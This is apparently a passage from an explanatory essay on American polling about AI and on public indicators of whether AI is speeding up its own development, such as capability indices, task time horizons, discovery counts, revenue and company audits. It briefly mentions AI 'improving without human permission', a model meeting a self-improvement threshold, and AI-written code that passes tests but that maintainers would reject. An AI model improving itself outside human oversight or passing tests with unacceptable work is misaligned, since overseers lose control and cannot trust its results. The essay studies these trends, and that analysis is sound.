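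But people also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them. At the end of May 2026, an Economist/YouGov poll included five statements adapted from remarks by Pope Leo XIV and by well-known leaders and critics of the AI industry. Some statements favoured AI and others opposed it, and majorities agreed with most of them (YouGov, 2026). *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* (Weimer, 2026) reports that three quarters of 1,604 respondents thought AI incapable of ethical decisions, and that a majority thought it would open up new possibilities and relieve suffering. Those two views are reasonably compatible, so agreeing with both sides doesn't always mean that people are confused.

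Political scientists have long known that many survey answers don't reflect settled opinions. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse showed that when researchers asked the same Americans the same policy question every two years, many changed sides with no apparent pattern. On one question, about the role of government in housing and electric power, the answers looked as though a small group had firm views and everyone else answered at random. The national totals barely moved because the random changes cancelled out. Pew's steady 50 to 52 percent could therefore include many people who are not consistently concerned about AI.

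Many respondents probably form an opinion on a subject as unfamiliar as AI research only when the interviewer asks. Second Raven adds in *What Do People Really Think About AI?* that respondents may not be judging the same thing. When Ipsos asked Americans in 2025 whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, they were almost evenly split. When Pew asked that year how they felt about AI, concern led excitement by five to one. A person who thinks of her satellite navigation when she hears "products and services", and of job losses when she hears "artificial intelligence in daily life", can honestly give a favourable answer to the first question and a worried answer to the second.

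### Good experiences and bad expectations

People who have used AI mostly like it. YouGov (2025) surveyed Americans in October 2025 and found that 58 percent had tried a chatbot. Of those, 85 percent had found chatbots helpful, and 40 percent described their experience as mostly positive, compared with 15 percent as mostly negative. A Harris poll for Just Capital, a non-profit that rates how companies treat workers and the public, also found that people rated AI's effect on them so far as positive.

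The same public expects AI's effects to get worse, so its worry must come largely from something other than its own experience with AI. Quinnipiac's trends are consistent with this. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had used AI to research topics that interested them rose from 37 to 51 percent, and the share who expected AI to do them more harm than good rose by 11 points. But Americans' views of how much AI already affected their daily lives hardly changed. In March 2026, 21 percent said "a lot" and 47 percent said "only a little" or "not at all".

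There was a similar gap between people's views of jobs in general and of their own job. In the March poll, 70 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56 percent a year before, but only 30 percent of employed people worried that AI might make their own job obsolete. Some of this may be wishful thinking, but both views can be right. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone who had predicted fewer jobs would be right, and so would nine out of ten workers who had thought their own job was safe.

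### Whether people think AI is speeding up its own development

These answers can be sorted using the five claims that people conflate when they say AI is taking off. Polls offer plenty of evidence on whether people find AI useful, some on whether they think it is improving, and much less on the claims that matter for an intelligence explosion.

| Claim | Closest evidence |
|---|---|
| AI is useful | 85% of chatbot users called chatbots helpful (YouGov, October 2025) |
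| AI is improving | 89% said AI was developing as fast as they had expected or faster (Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026) |
| The improvement is speeding up | None of these polls asked |
| AI is causing the speed-up | 59% saw AI systems "improving without human permission" as a good reason not to develop expert-level AI (Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025) |
| The speed-up will sustain itself | Few thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI (Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025) |

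The last two rows come from a survey about kinds of AI that did not yet exist. Bryson Gillette described expert-level AI to respondents as autonomous systems that match skilled professionals at a wide range of tasks, including running original research projects without human guidance. It described superhuman AI as far better than the best people at almost all intellectual work. It also told respondents that, according to many AI researchers, AI could go from expert-level to superhuman in only months or even weeks, because the systems could speed up their own improvement.

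Few respondents accepted this short statement of the intelligence explosion, although 75 percent thought that somebody would develop expert-level AI and 67 percent thought the same of superhuman AI. But they expected superhuman AI to take much longer than expert-level AI.

Their doubt may be justified, since obstacles such as limited computing power could delay the step to superhuman AI. METR later dated the start of Anthropic's acceleration to the month of the survey, so respondents could not have known about it. Someone could also doubt that expert-level AI would quickly produce something superhuman and still believe, correctly, that today's models help companies build the next ones. The survey measured what people expected of a hypothetical machine, not whether they had noticed a real acceleration.

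Pollsters could ask directly whether AI is improving faster than it was two years ago, more slowly, or at the same rate, and how much of the work of building new AI systems AI now does. A "don't know" option would matter more than usual, since a high share of those answers would itself be informative. Repeating the questions every six months would show whether a finding such as METR's had reached people who don't read about AI for pleasure.

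Some Americans evidently overestimate their knowledge of AI, so their own ratings are a poor guide to what they know. Bryson Gillette tested its respondents on 16 things that AI can or cannot do, and 24 percent got at least 12 right. Among these high scorers, 15 percent thought that governments or technical limits would prevent superhuman AI, compared with 31 percent of the lowest scorers and 36 percent of people who described their own knowledge of AI as advanced or expert. The scores also depend on what the sponsor counted as a correct answer.

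Distrust may stop people from accepting even good evidence of an acceleration, because the best evidence on the pace of AI research comes from inside AI companies. In September, 74 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of those companies. Gallup (2026) found that 27 percent trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent the year before. People are more likely to listen to university researchers, who were among the sources that Bryson Gillette's respondents trusted most for guidance on AI safety, though one in five trusted nobody.

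### The forecasts of experts

Expert forecasts, an obvious standard for judging what the public expects, were also uncertain and sometimes lagged behind events. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts in April and May 2026, and also surveyed superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If it arrived by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

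The institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is a far harder test than impressing a chatbot user. The dates are conditional on AGI arriving this century. An expert who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80 percent, or 40 percent, so her median date without that condition would be later than 2050.

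The 80 percent figure is not comparable to the 75 percent of Americans who thought somebody would develop expert-level AI, because it measures a typical expert's confidence rather than the share of people who chose a particular answer. If everybody in the country thought expert-level AI was 60 percent likely, all of them might choose "will be developed", and the poll result would be 100 percent. To compare the public with experts, pollsters would have to ask both groups for probabilities and dates, using the same definition.

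In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating progress. This doesn't show that 2050 is too late a forecast for AI doing every office job, because AI can do well on benchmarks long before then. But it does suggest that the experts underestimated the pace of AI, as did the 51 percent of Americans who found it faster than they had expected.

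### Concern, priority and action

People can express concern about AI in a poll without giving anything up, and that concern may have little influence on what they do. About eight in ten of AP-NORC's respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. But respondents could call every goal very important, so their answers don't show what they would give up for any of them. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. But most Americans think AI is developing too fast and would welcome the delay, so their support doesn't show that they would make a sacrifice for safety.

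A better test would ask people to weigh AI against their other worries. In the October 2025 YouGov survey, 53 percent thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity and 71 percent were concerned about being able to afford groceries, but YouGov did not ask them to choose between the two. A voter concerned about both may still vote based on food prices, because she buys food every week and has heard candidates promise to address its price.

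American voters who worry about AI have no obvious party to support. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither. The Washington Times (2026) reports that an earlier NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, conducted in late February and early March, found similar distrust, and that 57 percent believed AI's drawbacks outweigh its benefits while 34 percent believed the opposite. According to Diffusion, views on AI increasingly influence how people vote in Britain. That is possible, but AI is likely to seem more important to people in an interview about it than when they vote.

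The clearest political resistance to AI is opposition to data centres. Quinnipiac found in March that Americans opposed a data centre in their own community by 65 percent to 24. Of the opponents, 72 percent gave electricity costs as a reason, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise. Worry about the pace of AI may also have played a part, but respondents couldn't say so because Quinnipiac offered only those three reasons. Blocking data centres might slow AI research by limiting its computing power, whatever the motive.

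People used AI more as they grew more worried about it. The share of Americans who had never used it fell from 33 to 27 percent in the year to March 2026. People can worry about AI and still use it without hypocrisy. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who spoke to the Associated Press, uses AI to write assignments and wants the government to regulate it. Giving it up would make her work harder without noticeably slowing AI down.

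Many people see no way to affect what happens. In a May survey of 2,064 adults, two thirds thought government policy would certainly or probably fail to ensure that AI is used appropriately (CBS News, *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, 2026). Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving lorries running day and night on the motorway he uses. He expects AI to keep evolving and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

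## Which public signs a non-specialist can check

Anyone can check some of AI companies' progress, because several organisations publish figures on it for free. These figures measure different things, and most can't support the claims that matter for an intelligence explosion.

| Sign | What it measures | How late it arrives | What else could cause a change | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
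| Capability index | Scores on many benchmarks | Half a year or more | A bigger training run, catching up, re-scoring | AI is improving, and perhaps speeding up |
| Time horizon | Length of software tasks AI can do | Similar, but the best models are now off the scale | Too few long tasks | AI is improving |
| Release interval | Companies' launch schedules | At once | Competition, smaller steps | Very little |
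| Discovery counts | Published results in a few fields | Months | More searching, more money | AI is useful |
| Revenue | What customers pay | Months | Prices, market share | AI is useful |
| Independent audit | Records inside a company | About a year | Errors in the company's data | AI is speeding up, and why |

### The capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best free evidence on whether progress has sped up. According to Globaia, which republishes the index as a chart, Epoch estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of models that took several benchmarks. Epoch sets the arbitrary scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so a score is informative only when compared with another model's.

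The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored 174. At a rise of 14 points a year from GPT-5's score, the highest score would have been only about 168 by then. Bogaart and colleagues call the jump notable but point out that it is one data point.

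The previous record was 169, set by GPT-6 Astra 67 days earlier. A rise of five points in 67 days is equivalent to 27 points a year, almost double the trend. But if each score can easily be 2 points off, the error on that rate is about 15 points a year, so the rise could have happened without any acceleration.

Old scores also change when Epoch recalculates the index. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave Astra 166, three points less than it had in November. Three points is about eleven weeks of progress at the usual rate, so a reader who compared Astra's old score with Fable's new one would see too small a jump. Downloading all the scores again each time avoids this error.

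A single number also doesn't show how a model's skills differ. Lee put Astra at 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead with 167. Software engineering matters more for speeding up AI research, so a record driven by mathematics would be weaker evidence of a feedback loop.

Epoch AI found that the index's growth sped up around April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15, and noted that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. People had invented a better way to train AI, which is enough to explain the faster pace without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested for such changes by fitting several curves to old data and checking which best predicted data left out of the fit, a much better method than judging a graph by eye. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures.

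### How long a change in pace takes to show

Suppose the index used to rise 15 points a year and now rises 30. A new top model comes out every seven weeks, and scores scatter around the true trend by 2 points. That amount of scatter is realistic, since Epoch's 90 percent range for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166.

A reader who fits a straight line through the scores can calculate how far off its slope is likely to be:

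standard error of the slope = scatter ÷ √(sum of squared distances of the release dates from their midpoint)

Four releases take 21 weeks. They lie 10.5 and 3.5 weeks on either side of the midpoint, and the squares of those four distances add up to 245. The square root is 15.7 weeks, or 0.30 years. Dividing 2 points by 0.30 years gives an error of about 6.6 points a year. If the reader already knows the old rate, the change of 15 points is about 2.3 times the error.

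| Releases since the change | Weeks | Error in points a year | Change ÷ error | The same, if scores scatter by 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21 | 6.6 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 28 | 4.7 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 35 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 42 | 2.8 | 5.3 | 2.7 |

Researchers often treat a value of 2 as the minimum worth attention. With four releases, a real doubling would pass that threshold only about 60 percent of the time, because chance variation in the scores can hide it. With five, the figure rises to about 88 percent. If the scatter is 4 points, even six releases are barely enough.

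If companies hold each model for three months before releasing it, the 21-week wait grows to 34 weeks, or about eight months. By then, at double the old pace, they would have made what used to be 16 months' worth of progress. A smaller speed-up takes longer to detect. When METR included other companies' models, it estimated a speed-up of 1.4 times. At that pace, it would take seven releases over 42 weeks for the change to reach about 2.1 times the error, before adding any release delay.

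A single jump in scores can also look like faster progress. If scores rise by an extra 5 points between the second and third of four releases and then continue at 15 points a year, the fitted line still rises at 30 points a year. One unusually large training run could cause such a jump. The only way to tell the difference is to wait for more releases and see whether the steeper slope continues.

### Time horizons

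METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half of the time, is easier to grasp than an index score. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculated in early 2026 that the horizon had been doubling about every three and a half months since 2024, compared with every seven months before that. At the faster rate it grows about tenfold a year, rather than threefold. METR had suggested in its original report that progress might have sped up in 2024, but the estimate rested on only six data points, and the speed-up was not confirmed until January 2026.

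METR's tasks then became too short to measure the most capable models reliably. The longest takes a person 30 hours, and Todd estimated in the spring that Claude Mythos could manage tasks of about 40 hours. METR warned in May that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. A reader can still use the graph to see how far AI came between 2019 and early 2026, but not to tell whether progress has sped up since.

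Even below the ceiling, a few tasks can change the estimated horizon a lot. *How to game the METR plot* discusses Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an estimated horizon of 59 minutes even though it succeeded on almost 60 percent of tasks lasting one to two hours. It had failed every task between two and four hours, where METR had only six samples, and those failures lowered the whole fitted curve.

The choice of success rate also affects whether progress appears to be accelerating. Todd puts Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14 hours for a 50 percent chance of success and one hour for 80 percent. The first figure attracted attention when it was published, while the second was on trend or slightly below. Someone who sees both figures and then cites the more exciting one will report acceleration more often than it happens.

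Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark's design can't support the importance people attach to it. One good reason for caution is that passing a test is easier than doing acceptable work. METR's *Notes* include a finding from March 2026 that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code that passed the tests in a popular benchmark. This casts more doubt on the level AI has reached than on the trend, unless the share of unacceptable work is changing.

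### The interval between releases

Anyone can count launches, but the count is a poor guide because frequent launches feel like acceleration even when progress is steady. In Epoch's list of record-setting models, a new record came every 66 days on average between September 2024 and August 2025, and every 44 days over the next ten months. But the average gain per record fell from 2.7 points to 1.8, so the index rose at just under 15 points a year in both periods.

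The interval can also mislead in the other direction. Astra's record stood for 67 days, longer than any gap in those ten months, while METR was concluding that progress at Anthropic had doubled in pace. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026) eight days after Fable 5.2 took the record. Launches by two companies in the same fortnight don't show how long either model took to build.

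### Counting discoveries

If AI were transforming research, discoveries should be arriving faster. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) collected every public data series its researchers could find and looked for a change around January 2026. The results differ sharply between fields.

Security flaws in software showed the clearest increase. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed 6 in all of 2025 and 39 by 5 August 2026. AI found at least 18 of them. Microsoft was listing flaws at about two and a half times its 2025 rate, but credited AI in only 1.3 percent of the entries. In the first half of 2026, the number of flaws that criminals are known to have used rose 10 percent on the previous six months, compared with 45 percent for all reported flaws.

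In mathematics, the number of new combinatorics papers on the main preprint server roughly doubled between January and July, though more papers need not mean more knowledge. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found that papers did not contain more theorems, figures or tables than before, and that theorems had no fewer errors. METR therefore also checked lists of famous open problems. AI had helped to solve three of them in 2026, which METR considered weak evidence of acceleration.

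In late November the blogger Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859 and perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. If the proof holds up, it is extraordinary evidence of what AI can do, but much weaker evidence of how fast AI is improving. The hypothesis is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, and mathematicians had solved only one of them in 26 years, which is too few to measure a rate.

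METR found no clear acceleration in making algorithms more efficient, the field closest to AI research. In one public contest, the goal is to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on the same hardware. AI had made five contributions to the contest, which accounted for a fairly small share of the total progress. The chess program Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year, as it had for over a decade.

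This doesn't prove that nothing is happening inside AI companies, which METR agrees may be keeping such discoveries to themselves. METR also suggests that people may have spent far more on looking for security flaws than on anything else. Discovery counts are good evidence that AI is useful for some kinds of research, but they can't yet show whether AI is speeding up its own development.

### Revenue and the price of computing

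Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

A change in market share could make these figures look like acceleration. Suppose one company earns $90 million and triples its revenue every year, while another earns $10 million and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has risen. Todd saw this happening as fast-growing Anthropic caught up with OpenAI. Looking at each company separately avoids the mistake.

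He also watches the price of renting AI chips, which had been falling by about 30 percent a year and then rose by 30 percent in four months. If AI workers became much more valuable, companies would bid up the price of the chips that run those workers. A popular new product or a shortage of chips would also raise the price.

Figures on computing capacity are more useful for testing whether extra chips explain faster AI progress. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If the capability index sped up while this growth rate stayed the same, extra chips would be a less likely cause, but still a possible one, because one company can expand its capacity faster than the world does.

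### Audits and company figures

Only evidence from inside a company can show whether AI caused an acceleration. The main example, METR's assessment of Anthropic, came out thirteen months after the change it described. A reader can't repeat the analysis but can check who paid for it, what the investigators saw and what the company removed.

Companies also publish their own figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 percent. The rate varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for one kind of programming. Figures from two dates are too few to show acceleration. OpenAI thinks AI companies should have to report such indicators. If they all reported them for the same tasks every quarter, ordinary readers would have a much better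 sign than any they have now.

OpenAI has also made some new disclosures. Zvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's own "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. In *AI #197*, Zvi reports that OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its basic models has changed over time, and has suggested using it to help pace frontier AI development. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, so lower is better. It depends less on the choice of test questions than a benchmark score does, but the public still has to trust OpenAI's figures.

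### A personal test

People can also test AI on work they know well. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* tested AI agents on three tasks that Epoch staff had done. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, later tried six models on such tasks. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

The nurse could do something similar with 20 tasks that are hard enough for today's AI to fail many of them, such as planning a rota with awkward constraints or finding the dosing error in an invented case. She saves the exact wording, any files, the answers, the date, and the model's name and settings. When a new model comes out, she runs all 20 again in fresh chats. A friend then removes the model names and shuffles the old and new answers to each task, and the nurse picks the better answer in each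 pair.

Even when the nurse judges answers without knowing which model wrote them, the model's manner can sway her. Zvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra was mostly negative because, although it solved extremely hard problems, it often misunderstood what people wanted. The nurse should therefore decide in advance whether she is scoring correctness or how pleasant the answer is to use.

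If a user prefers the new model's answer in 15 cases out of 20, she has decent evidence of improvement, since chance alone would produce a result that good only about 2 percent of the time. Acceleration is far harder to show. Suppose successive models, released at equal intervals, get 30, 45 and 70 percent of her 20 tasks right. The second gain is 10 points larger than the first, but if each result is like a coin toss weighted to match the pass rate, the standard error on that difference is about 27 points. She would need more than 500 tasks to distinguish the difference from chance.

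Even 500 tasks might mislead her. If most are of medium difficulty, a model improving at a steady pace will pass a few at first, then many at once, then the last few slowly. Her choice of tasks would cause these changes in pace. She also cannot tell from any set of answers whether the model improved because AI helped to build it, because the company bought more chips or because someone changed a default setting.

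The Center for AI Safety runs a much larger test of this kind, in which people compare AI's work on real freelance projects with a paid professional's. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the share of the best AI's work that was acceptable rose from 2.5 to 15.8 percent. Anyone who doesn't want to go through 20 tasks can follow that figure instead, though it has the same limits.

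### Writing down what would change one's mind

All of these signs are open to interpretation, so it helps to decide in advance what they would mean. In the spring, Todd listed what he would watch over the next three months, including whether the next one or two big models scored above the trend on Epoch's index. Claude Fable 5 came out in June and scored 162, almost exactly where it would be if scores had risen 14 points a year since GPT-5. Because Todd had named the test beforehand, the result counted against an acceleration in publicly released models, though it couldn't rule one out inside Anthropic.

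A forecast also needs a measure that will still work when the forecast is due to be checked. *METR Time Horizons* clearly predicted that growth in the horizon would slow in 2026 or 2027, but the best models soon exceeded the range METR could measure, so nobody could check the prediction properly. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) chose a more durable marker. It defined acceleration as a two-year period before 2029 with more progress than the six years from 2018 to 2024, so that a year of progress at the old rate would happen every four months. It measured progress by how much extra computing the old methods would have needed to match the new models. Ordinary readers can't calculate this themselves, but they can hold forecasters to the definition.

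A forecaster's stated odds show how surprised they should be by what happens. Zvi reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, had given about a 4 percent chance to benchmark trends accelerating as they did. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his median date for an AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. One surprise at 4 percent doesn't make someone a bad forecaster, but Kokotajlo's stated odds made it hard to claim he had expected the acceleration all along, or to justify ignoring it.

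The nurse might write, "I think there is a 30 percent chance that the index is now rising twice as fast. I will check after five more record-setting models." If the index is rising twice as fast, she has about an 88 percent chance of seeing a rise that stands out by twice the error. If it isn't, she has about a 2 percent chance. Seeing such a rise should increase her estimate from 30 percent to about 94 percent, and not seeing it should reduce it to 5 percent. In practice she should be less certain than these figures imply, because they ignore one-off jumps and re-scoring, but one result must still raise her estimate and the other must lower it. If she would be equally worried or equally calm after either result, her view isn't based on the index.

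She should also stick to the date, because checking after every launch makes a chance result more likely. Watching many signs has the same effect. If ten unrelated signs each have a 2 percent chance of appearing by luck, someone who watches all ten will see at least one about a fifth of the time. Her note should also name separate evidence for the cause, such as an outside audit finding that AI accounts for most of the speed-up. Otherwise a faster index could persuade her that AI is building itself, when she has seen only that it is improving faster.
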